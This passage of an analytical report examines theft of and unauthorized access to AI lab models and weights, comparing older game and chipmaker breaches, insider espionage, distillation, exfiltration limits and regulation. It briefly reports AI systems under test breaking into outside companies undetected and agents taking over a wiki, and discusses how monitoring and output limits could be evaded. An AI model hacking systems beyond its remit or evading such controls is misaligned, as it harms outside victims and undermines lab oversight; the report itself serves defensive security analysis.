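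Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. That denial is probably true, but it doesn't cover the Slack messages. Staff discussions of advanced models could easily include the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to compartmentalise.

OpenAI had two further incidents in 2026 that are harder to classify. Yildirim mentions an ethical hack, made public in September, that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Such an account might hold old conversations that reveal details of the employee's work, and might also have access to models unavailable to ordinary users. OpenAI also confirmed a breach of some employees' devices, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. As with LiteLLM, the attackers had tampered with shared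 code that programmers download, this time through a service called npm. An employee's computer is a useful starting point for a theft, but a breach of one doesn't establish that anyone reached a model.

### A recorder behind the television

Some of the most serious accusations are against employees. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room in San Francisco. An engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 was arrested on 9 October and charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

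*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Executives regularly used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and the engineer was not authorised to attend those meetings. Before the recorder appeared, he had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. On 5 October he allegedly went back and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag in another room, containing a second, similar recorder.

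Prosecutors have since said that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, as Moon reported in November in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Yildirim writes that the FBI was exploring whether the engineer had meant to pass information to the Saudi government.

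These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent. It is also unclear how much the recorder captured. OpenAI thought someone had installed it around 28 September, about two days before the discovery, and the recorder's contents were encrypted.

If the prosecutors are right, the aim was to get knowledge and possibly copies of documents, but no one has publicly alleged that he took weights. Technical controls on files would have done little against the recorder or the photographs. A lab can block uploads from its computers, but it can't easily stop an employee from photographing a screen with a phone.

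The Google case is better established, because a jury decided it. In January 2026 jurors in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid detection at first. The files were about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. They would help someone build such a data centre, but they didn't contain a finished model.

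xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a related accusation in August 2025. It sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A company's lawsuit against a departing employee is much weaker evidence than a conviction, and a good deal of what such a person knows would leave with him in any case.

### LLaMA and Mistral

Model weights have leaked at least twice, and both times the developer had already given them to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

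The LLaMA leak was copy theft in the sense that people got the weights without Meta's permission, but the model was hardly a secret. Meta had described it in a paper and was giving the weights to many people, any of whom could have passed them on. In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

The Mistral leak more closely resembles the theft of an unreleased model. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that its answers were similar to those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its own service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

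Mensch played down the loss, as expected, but he gave specific details. He said the model was an old one that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2, whose weights were already public. The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning that someone had stored its numbers less precisely to make the file smaller, which usually lowers quality somewhat.

An employee of one of Mistral's partners took a copy of Miqu, a set of weights that Mistral had never published. No hacking was necessary because the partner, a customer, already had the file. The Discord group also got in through a business partner of the lab, but it was sending requests to an endpoint, so its access could be ended, while Miqu has stayed in circulation.

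### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

No public case appears to show anyone stealing the weights of a leading unreleased model. The closest case is Miqu, which was neither new nor among the strongest models of its time. Anthropic said that Cathedral's researchers had not reached any weights. In April, it said only that it was investigating the Discord group's access and had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment. But the reports don't suggest that the group had a copy of the weights.

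How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. If a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would cut the odds that one had happened by 90%. If the chance were 20%, hearing of none would cut the odds by only 20%.

For thieves who want money or attention, the first assumption is more realistic. An extortion gang that had the weights of Mythos would have good reason to say so, and would probably publish part of the file as proof. Leaked weights also attract users quickly, and people who know a model well can often recognise it, as happened with Miqu. The absence of such claims or leaks is therefore fairly good evidence that no such gang has taken a leading model and tried to profit from it openly.

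It is much weaker evidence about a government or competitor that wanted to use the model privately. The public would probably hear of such a theft only if the lab noticed and disclosed it, or if somebody inside talked. Labs don't always volunteer bad news. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune in September, found that OpenAI had also failed to disclose that its AI agents had taken over a German wiki, and that it confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

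Labs do not always notice security incidents. In July Anthropic admitted that AI systems it was testing had broken into three outside companies undetected earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). Labs probably watch the machines that store their model weights more closely than they watch a test environment. Copying a file of about a terabyte should also be easier to spot than a few odd requests, although a thief could copy it in small pieces over weeks.

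## Which weaknesses recur across the cases

Five of the cases are detailed enough to compare step by step: Half-Life 2, Grand Theft Auto VI in 2022, Nvidia, Microsoft and Mythos Preview. Several cells in the table are marked "not known" because neither the company nor the intruders have given a usable answer, and guessing would make the cases look more alike than they may have been. The table leaves out Cyberleek's 2026 leak because nobody has established where the material came from.

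| Case | First access | Third-party involvement | Reach of that access | How the company found out | Control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Life 2, 2003 | An account with a blank password, according to the intruder | Possibly a server belonging to another company, Tangis | Other passwords, then the whole network | Odd activity on Gabe Newell's email and computer, then the published code | A password on every account; a firewall between Tangis and Valve |
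| Grand Theft Auto VI, 2022 | A contractor-linked account, after a false story about a lost password | Yes, through that account | The internal network, where a former employee's login opened a development system | Not known whether Rockstar noticed before the thief posted videos and messaged staff | An identity check before restoring a login; removal of the former employee's login |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Not known; possibly a login from a call to the help desk | Not known | Not known for the first login; the group later had password hashes, certificates and company files | Not known | Not known; a help-desk identity check if the call worked |
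| Microsoft, 2022 | One account; how the group got it is not known | Not known | Source code, from over 250 projects according to the group | Its own investigation, before the thieves announced the theft | Narrower access to source code; for the login itself, not known |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's account and a guessed address | Yes, an outside firm that evaluated models | Queries to Mythos, possibly to other unreleased models | Probably a report from outside, about two weeks later | A check on whether that account may use that model |

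### Five suspected weaknesses

In all five cases, the intruder may have started with one valid account, but the strength of the evidence varies. Microsoft said the thieves had compromised a single account. Prosecutors described the Rockstar logins to a jury. For Mythos, Bloomberg's unnamed source described the contractor's role, and Anthropic's remark about a vendor environment is consistent with that description. For Half-Life 2, the only evidence is Gembe's own statement. Nvidia confirmed that the intruder took employee logins, but the intruder may have stolen them after getting in rather than used them to get in.

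One account was not always enough to complete the theft. Kurtaj needed the former employee's login to reach the game, and Gembe had to crack more passwords. Either theft might have failed at that second step, even though the intruder was already inside.

Another suspected weakness is that accounts can reach more than their owners' jobs require. Rockstar is the clearest example, because someone who has left the company needs no access at all. Mythos is nearly as clear, if the people involved were the same contractors who used models outside their assigned work. Microsoft is arguable. It deliberately lets staff read a lot of code and considers that safe, so it counts as an example only if that policy was a mistake. Valve is a poor example, because Gembe got most of his access by exploiting flaws and the first account may have had fairly modest rights.

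The five cases give little support to the common claim that intruders use chat and document tools to get from one system to the next. Kurtaj got into Rockstar's Slack, but the trial reports describe him using it to threaten the company and don't describe him finding a password there. Nobody has said what the intruders searched at Nvidia or Microsoft. The Discord group used leaked details of Anthropic's address format, but those reportedly came from a breach at a supplier rather than from anyone's chat.

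The better evidence comes from other break-ins. Intruders used Slack on their way into Electronic Arts, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard of others who got into a company's internal document store and found instructions for accessing source code. Even if such instructions contain no passwords, an intruder who has taken over an employee's account could learn from them what a new employee would: which system to open, whom to ask for permission and what to say. The weakness is real, but it would be wrong to say that it caused most of the five thefts.

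Suppliers were a way in at Rockstar and Anthropic. Tangis would be a third case if the fan-written account of Gembe's route is right, although it was a company run by Newell's brother, not a supplier. It is not known whether suppliers were a way in at Nvidia or Microsoft. Microsoft did note that many organisations outsource their help desks, and that the group tried to exploit this when it called help desks, especially where the staff can raise an account's level of access. At such a company, a caller who fools a supplier's employee could get an administrator's rights without speaking to anyone at the company.

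Finally, companies tend to discover breaches late, or learn of them from the thief. Anthropic appears to have learned about the Discord group from outside the company. Valve noticed something was wrong, but the intruder copied the source code while Newell was still trying to work out what it was. Rockstar may have learned from Kurtaj's posts, though it has never said so. Microsoft is the exception, because threat intelligence (information that security teams collect about attackers and their plans) had already led it to investigate the compromised account.

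Late discovery is expected when thieves use real accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that an intruder with a legitimate login leaves records that look like an employee's normal work. The count is also biased toward late discoveries, because a company that quietly caught an intruder on the first day would probably not be in the table.

A lab can also overlook a problem for a long time when nobody is stealing anything. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block dangerous biological and chemical requests had been missing from its contractors' platforms for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the disclosure, notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk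 surface". The contractors who obtained an API key were working on the same platforms, and the route they used stayed open for several weeks. The failure to consider those platforms a risk may help explain why both problems lasted.

### How the number of accounts changes the risk

David Lindner, the security chief who said the Mythos leak was bound to happen, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the more organisations Anthropic added, the more likely it was that someone without permission would get in.

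Suppose that N accounts offer a possible route to an unreleased model. Each has a chance p of falling into an intruder's hands during a year, and an intruder who has one gets as far as the model with chance q. A given account then leads to a breach with chance pq, and fails to with chance 1 − pq. If the accounts are independent of each other, the chance that none of them leads to a breach is (1 − pq) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

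1 − (1 − pq)^N

As an invented example, let p be 0.1%, so that an intruder compromises one account in a thousand each year, and let q be 1, so that every account gives direct access to the model. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then about 95% with 3,000 accounts and about 5% with 50, even though the people in both groups are equally careful.

If the lab keeps the 3,000 accounts but only one compromised account in ten leads to the model, q is 0.1 and the chance falls to about 26%. To get down to 5% without removing any accounts, the lab would have to stop the intruder about 59 times out of 60. Cutting the accounts from 3,000 to 50, also a sixty-fold reduction, would have nearly the same effect under the formula, because the chance depends essentially on the product of N, p and q.

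Small improvements do little when that product is large. Halving p for the 3,000 accounts, perhaps through better training, lowers the risk only from 95% to 78%, so a lab that halved its number of compromised accounts could still expect a breach in most years.

The value of q depends on what the thief wants. If staff can use a model through an ordinary internal endpoint, any employee's account has a q close to 1 for query access. The q for copying the weights should be far lower, since most of those accounts have no access to the machines that store the weights. So in a given year, the same lab could have a 95% chance of a thief gaining some query access and a small chance of a thief copying the weights.

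### Accounts that fail together

Real accounts are not independent, because they may share a help desk, a login system, a supplier or software that an attacker has tampered with. One failure can therefore expose many accounts at once.

If p stays at 0.1% for each account but compromises come in clusters, the formula overstates the chance of at least one breach, because there are fewer separate occasions on which something goes wrong. In the extreme case, where all 3,000 accounts are compromised together or not at all, the chance is only 0.1%, but a breach gives the intruder every account, including the administrators'.

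The other effect is more worrying for a lab that has already cut its accounts. An estimate of p usually comes from ordinary mishaps, such as one person's infected laptop, and may leave out the shared failures. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that a caller persuades the help desk to hand over an account that can reach the model. With 50 accounts, the total risk is then about 10% instead of 5%. Cutting to ten accounts lowers it only to about 6%, and further cuts can't bring it below 5% until the lab fixes the help desk.

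Accounts also differ in how easy they are to steal. A company might have 2,900 staff accounts, each with a 0.01% chance of being compromised in a year, and 100 contractor accounts, each with a 1% chance because the contractors work on their own computers. If one compromised account is enough to reach the model, the yearly risk is about 73%. Without the contractors, it would be about 25%. Removing or protecting about 3% of the accounts would therefore eliminate most of the risk, and an average value of p would hide that.

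Attackers look for those weak accounts. They can try one person after another, and when a trick works at one company, they have reason to repeat it at the next, as Kurtaj did in September 2022. p is probably higher for an account at a famous lab than for a similar account elsewhere, and it may rise on the day the lab announces a model that few people can use. Defenders can learn too, if the first employee to receive a strange call reports it and the company warns everyone else.

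Nobody outside the labs can put real numbers into the formula. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access. This would supply part of N, but it would miss contractors and partners unless the lab counted them too.

### What each control costs

Reducing the number of accounts that can access an unreleased model's weights disrupts work much less than reducing the number that can query it. Most engineers who use the model to write code never need the weights, so losing access to them would have little effect on their work. Researchers who study the model's inner workings would be affected more, because some of them need the weights or tools that run right next to them. But if a lab limited queries to 50 people, nearly everyone else would have to work with an older model, which would be a serious loss at a company where Claude writes most of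 the code.

Phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, lowers p. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that many organisations still struggle to adopt stronger methods because these are awkward to use and don't fit existing ways of working. People lose keys and forget them at home. That inconvenience seems tolerable for a lab with a few thousand well-paid technical staff.

AI agents' accounts are harder to protect because an agent can't touch a hardware key. Agents log in with API keys or tokens instead. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. If each has a long-lived key, the lab may have protected its human accounts but left ten times as many agent accounts open to anyone who finds a key in a script. Keys that expire after one task would help, but engineers would have to build a system to issue them, and long experiments would fail whenever that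 system broke down.

An attacker with a stolen session token can bypass even a hardware key. Some victims of Lapsus$ and similar groups responded by making staff log in again more often. The board also suggested a less disruptive approach, in which the online service replaces the token every hour or so without the employee noticing, so that a stolen copy soon stops working.

Expiring access removes permissions automatically unless somebody renews them. Rockstar's former employee is the obvious case for it, but it also helps with current staff who need a model for one project and then forget they still have access. If each of the 3,000 people in the example had access for only one month of the year, the risk would fall from 95% to about 22%. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a patient thief could wait for the renewal or request it in the employee's name. Expiring access also causes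 frequent small interruptions, and occasionally an experiment stops over a weekend because a permission ran out on Friday night.

The usual advice is to give suppliers a separate environment, with its own accounts and no connection to the lab's main network. Some victims in the board's review made their suppliers use virtual desktops, where the contractor sees the screen of a computer that the client controls. A lab with a separate environment would have to maintain a second set of tools and move each new model across before outsiders could test it, which could delay an evaluation that is already short of time.

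The Mythos case shows the limits of separation. Anthropic said the activity hadn't spread beyond the vendor's environment, so the separation may have worked as designed, but the group could still use Mythos. The missing safeguard was probably a list of which models each outside account may query. Such a list is easy to write but tedious to keep current when a lab produces new versions every few weeks.

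Personal devices are another weak point. The thefts at Disney and Uber both started on one. One company in the board's review stopped staff from using their own devices in high-risk parts of the business, and another accepted logins only from machines it managed. Banning personal computers would cost a lab little more than a second laptop for each of its own staff, but it may cost a contractor with hundreds of part-time workers more than the contract is worth.

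Query logs can help a lab end an intrusion sooner, although they don't keep anyone out. To catch intruders like the Discord group, a lab would have to check whether each user's job involves the model, as well as whether the request looks dangerous. One organisation in the board's review started recording features of each Slack session so that it could detect when a token was used on a different machine, and a lab could do the same for its endpoints.

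A complete log of what researchers ask an unreleased model would put many of their best ideas in one searchable place, which is what compartmentalisation is supposed to prevent. The lab would need to guard the logs nearly as well as the weights, and some staff would be less frank with the model if they knew a security team could read everything.

Help-desk checks, such as the video calls that one company in the board's review introduced, probably give the most protection for the effort. Microsoft also advises companies to block the registration of new devices and MFA methods when a login looks risky. That would interfere with the enrolment step that Lapsus$ seems to have found hardest. Software can now imitate a face, so video is weaker evidence of identity than it was in 2023, and a lab might also ask the employee's manager to confirm the request.

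By a rough estimate, the reset check takes little staff time. If 3,000 employees each needed one reset a year and the check added ten minutes, the company would lose 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. Adding one minute to logging in every working day would take the same staff about 11,500 hours a year, nearly six people's working time. Employees face the reset check only on the rare day they need a reset, but an attacker has to get past it every time he uses that route.

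It is better to make these changes before an attack. Victims that made them during one often disrupted their own business, and some didn't know which systems they could safely switch off because they had no up-to-date list.

### What labs and lawmakers ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, covers several of these controls. The version in force since 8 July separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

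Anthropic's strictest recommendations on internal access are for models that could replace a lab's researchers or dramatically speed up their work. It thinks that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should get no significant help from such a model in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require strong compartmentalisation, monitoring or other controls on staff and contractors, including the chief executive. It also recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels. For less capable models, its recommendations include precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

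Anthropic's plan for the most capable models relies heavily on logs. The company wants what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical AI development work and AI systems that search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would be a good remedy for late discovery, but it would also create the tempting target described above. The plan's wording on compartmentalisation is weaker because it appears among the recommendations to the industry.

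In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and has asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These changes followed incidents in which models under test broke into other companies, so their main purpose is to contain the models. Some should also help against human intruders, because the same monitoring would show a stolen account suddenly starting to run agents.

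Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months and which cover its security controls as well as its models. The 186-page August report includes the missing filters and the stolen API key. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it also has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Without these reports, the public would know much less about how access inside a lab goes wrong. But readers learn about a failure months afterwards, and the lab decides how much detail to include.

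Anthropic is probably easier to criticise than its competitors because it has written more down. Microsoft's framework restricts access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams, which is stricter than much of what Anthropic has promised about access to weights.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is less specific. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't prescribe a login method, a limit on accounts or a help-desk check. A developer has to report unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the authorities might never learn of a theft under that provision if it hurts nobody at first.

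The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more detailed. Under the code, developers should restrict access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, enforce this with MFA, and review permissions at least every six months. This would limit the number of accounts with access, and the reviews would remove outdated permissions, but a former employee's login could still work for half a year.

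Some critics think rules pay too little attention to models that never go on sale. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. According to thezvi, Anthropic rates its Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends it only for internal use, so a rule that applied at release would never apply to it.

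The missing safeguards also make a stolen account more dangerous. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that labs had often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). An intruder using an employee's login at such a lab might get answers that the public version of the model would refuse to give.

Both the California law and the most detailed part of the EU code focus on the weights, understandably, because a lab can't take back a stolen copy. But the Discord group didn't access any weights. A developer could have met those requirements in full while unauthorized users built websites with its most restricted model.

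## Where the comparison with AI models fails

Games studios and chipmakers are harmed when a thief copies their files, but someone can use a lab's unreleased model without copying the file. Model weights are also larger than most stolen source code and need expensive hardware to run. A stolen model may hurt people who have never dealt with the lab. Some of these differences make AI labs safer than the older cases suggest, and others make them less safe.

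### Using a model without copying it

Somebody has to copy a game build before they can play a stolen version, but a thief with query access to an AI model can use it immediately. The lab can end that access by closing the account, an option that Valve and Rockstar didn't have.

The thief keeps the answers, though, and a large collection of them can be valuable. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges.

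In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broader accusation that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say this made the companies' own models significantly quicker and cheaper to develop.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and the agencies work for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so neither is a neutral source. Chinese documents support at least the general claim. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones.

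The accounts in Anthropic's case sent fewer than 700 requests each on average, which is easy to hide among the customers of a public service. An unreleased model has far fewer users. To make 16 million requests in the two weeks that the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview, a thief would have to send about 13 every second. A contractor's account doing that would stand out in the logs. But a thief could send far fewer requests by concentrating on one skill, such as finding flaws in software.

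*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that distilled models also tend to fall well short of the original. A few weeks of query access is therefore probably worth much less to a competitor than the weights, though it may be worth nearly as much as the weights to a criminal who wants one working exploit.

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

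Copying the terabyte of weights in a trillion-parameter model takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have. The Half-Life 2 source code that first appeared online was roughly 100 megabytes and would take about 8 seconds. At that speed, a lab has most of a day to notice the theft while the copying is under way, whereas Valve would have had only seconds.

But code from 2003 is an unusually small thing to steal. A large modern game can take up more than 100 gigabytes, which would take over two hours to copy at the same 100 megabits per second, and intruders have taken more than that. 404 Media put the Disney theft at 1.1 terabytes. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a similar amount from Nvidia, and even the roughly 150 gigabytes that the Cyber Safety Review Board listed as released would take more than three hours to copy. In the three days Kurtaj had inside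 Rockstar, a connection of that speed could have carried three copies of the model.

The size of a model's weights doesn't prevent theft by itself, but it helps when a lab limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind, among more than 100 security controls for its weights. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights out before being detected, even after breaking through most of its other defences.

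Slowing a theft helps because it gives the lab more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the defender has the same chance of detecting the thief each day. If that chance is 5%, a one-day theft succeeds 95% of the time and a 60-day theft about 5% of the time. They also found that compressing the weights first could cut a theft from months to days, though they tested this on models much smaller than the leading ones. A lab that bases its limit on outgoing data on the size of the weights as stored on its own disks may therefore set the limit too high.

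The limit on output must also allow ordinary work. Experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

A rough calculation suggests why they disagreed. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents wrote 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, together they would produce 6 megabytes of text a second. A limit high enough to let all that text leave the protected computers would also let a terabyte of weights out in about two days.

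Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending labs against the most capable states. They want hardware to limit how much data can leave, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the intruder, but they say this works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They mainly suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area and sending out only the results. Training one model across several distant data centres might then become impossible, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only on encrypted drives that someone carries between them.

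Shorter answers would help too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers concisely, then compressed the text to about 3% of its original size. If the limit were lowered by the same proportion, the two-day theft in the example would take about two months.

In a more extreme experiment, a small model asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions, received only ten bits in reply, and then revised its own answer. It solved 23% of a set of school maths problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had solved. But it solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from the second attempt.

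A tight limit on outgoing data may prevent theft of the weights, but it won't stop an intruder with someone else's login from getting useful answers from the model, because a valuable answer can be very short.

### Running stolen weights

Anyone with a suitable home computer could run the leaked build of Half-Life 2. Running a model with a terabyte of weights takes roughly a terabyte of fast memory, which means a server full of AI chips, so a leaked leading model would not spread among ordinary users as quickly as a leaked game.

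Hardware is a much smaller obstacle to a thief with money. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Those figures are old, and prices differ between models, but running a model is still far cheaper than training it. A criminal group could rent a server by the hour. Smaller models need much less hardware, and the smallest version of LLaMA ran on laptops.

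Hardware costs matter more to someone who wants to use a stolen model on a large scale. One server is enough to look for flaws in a bank's software, but running tens of thousands of research agents, as Anthropic does, takes data centres full of chips. US export controls make those chips harder for Chinese companies to get. A state short of chips might therefore gain less from stolen weights than the model's owner would lose.

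### Teenagers and intelligence services

RAND's study sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind them. These classes can be used to compare the attention-seeking young thieves of the older cases with an intelligence service.

| Class | Comparable to | Time and budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
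| OC2 | One capable security specialist with their own tools | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months, up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources behind them | A year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
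| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes. A system at SL3, for example, can likely stop attacks up to OC3. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used all five classes, unchanged, in July 2026.

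Some of the older thefts belong near the bottom of the table, judging by the time and money they took. Kurtaj broke into Rockstar and copied what he wanted over a weekend, using a television and a phone. The hackers who stole from Electronic Arts paid $10 for their first token. Lapsus$ is harder to place because one member offered phone company staff up to $20,000 a week, which would have used up an OC2 budget in a few days.

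These cases therefore show little about how a state would attack, but they show which companies a state could have stolen from with little effort. In RAND's scheme, each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can, so an intelligence service can also phone a help desk, and it can hire a more convincing caller. Even SL1, RAND's lowest security level, calls for MFA, sound passwords and limiting people's access to what they need. Valve's blank password and the former employee's login at Rockstar both failed to meet that standard.

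A lab that would have stopped Kurtaj might still lose its model weights to a state. RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a lab and judged that eight were probably out of reach for attackers in categories OC1 to OC3 but feasible for those in OC4 or OC5. A company that studied only the thefts of Half-Life 2 and Grand Theft Auto VI might never think to defend against those eight. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any collection of known cases, including the one in this report, will therefore make such attacks look rarer than they are.

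The experts agreed much less about these attackers than about amateurs. Some believed SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so the upper levels are better treated as informed guesses than as measurements.

Labs' current security is also hard to judge. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they are prepared for criminals and insiders but not for states. Anthropic says its 2025 controls mainly address sophisticated non-state attackers, which is consistent with that rating. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's standard did cover some state-sponsored programmes, but only those using broad, untargeted methods.

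Other evidence suggests a lower level of security. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A lab that did this would not meet even RAND's second security level (SL2), which requires weights to stay on servers. The practice may have ended since the talk. Labs have good reasons not to publish their weak points, so outsiders can't check any of these estimates.

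In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Their draft calls for a network with no outside connections, specially built rooms, better security features in AI chips, and two people present whenever someone works near the most sensitive systems. Most of this takes years to prepare, so a lab that waits until a state is clearly interested will be too late. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

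Robert Joyce, who sat on the US board that reviewed Lapsus$, is thanked for contributing to the draft. The draft's recommendations go far beyond his board's on text-message codes and SIM swaps, which is reasonable because the attackers are different.

AI is also changing which attackers belong in which class. RAND rates an operation by how many skilled people it is comparable to, and agents can now do some of those people's work, as Cathedral's did at Anthropic. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A few teenagers with a strong model might now manage an attack that would have needed a professional gang in 2022. If so, anyone judging by the old cases will underestimate such attackers.

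### Harm to people outside the company

People still buy games that have leaked, as the first-day sales of Grand Theft Auto VI showed, and Rockstar and Take-Two bore most of the known cost of its 2022 leak. The older cases did some harm to others, since criminals used Nvidia's stolen certificates to disguise malicious software. But Half-Life 2 was not being withheld because it was dangerous, as an unreleased AI model might be.

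Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of the damage it could do to other people's software. Anyone who stole its weights could remove the safeguards and share the altered model with any number of people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes this danger for powerful models in general. The victims would then be hospitals, banks or anyone else with unrepaired software. The amount a lab spent on lawyers and investigators, which is the figure courts heard in the Rockstar case, would be an almost useless measure of the harm from such a theft.

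An AI model's lead over its rivals doesn't last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival needs an eighth as much computing power to match a model after two years. By then, several companies that couldn't match it when it was new may be able to do so without stealing anything.

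A theft therefore mostly brings forward something that would have happened anyway. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, but this is possible only if the owner was years ahead. A lab whose rivals are six months behind would lose at most about six months of advantage.

If somebody had stolen the weights of Mythos Preview on the first day, the members of Project Glasswing would have lost their head start in fixing their software. The same theft a year later would probably do much less damage, because many of the flaws would have been fixed and other companies might be selling comparable models.

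Models go out of date, which also helps protect them, because a slow theft may leave the thief with a model that few people still want. At about 250 kilobits a second, a terabyte takes a year to copy, so limits on outgoing data can be worthwhile even if they don't make theft impossible.

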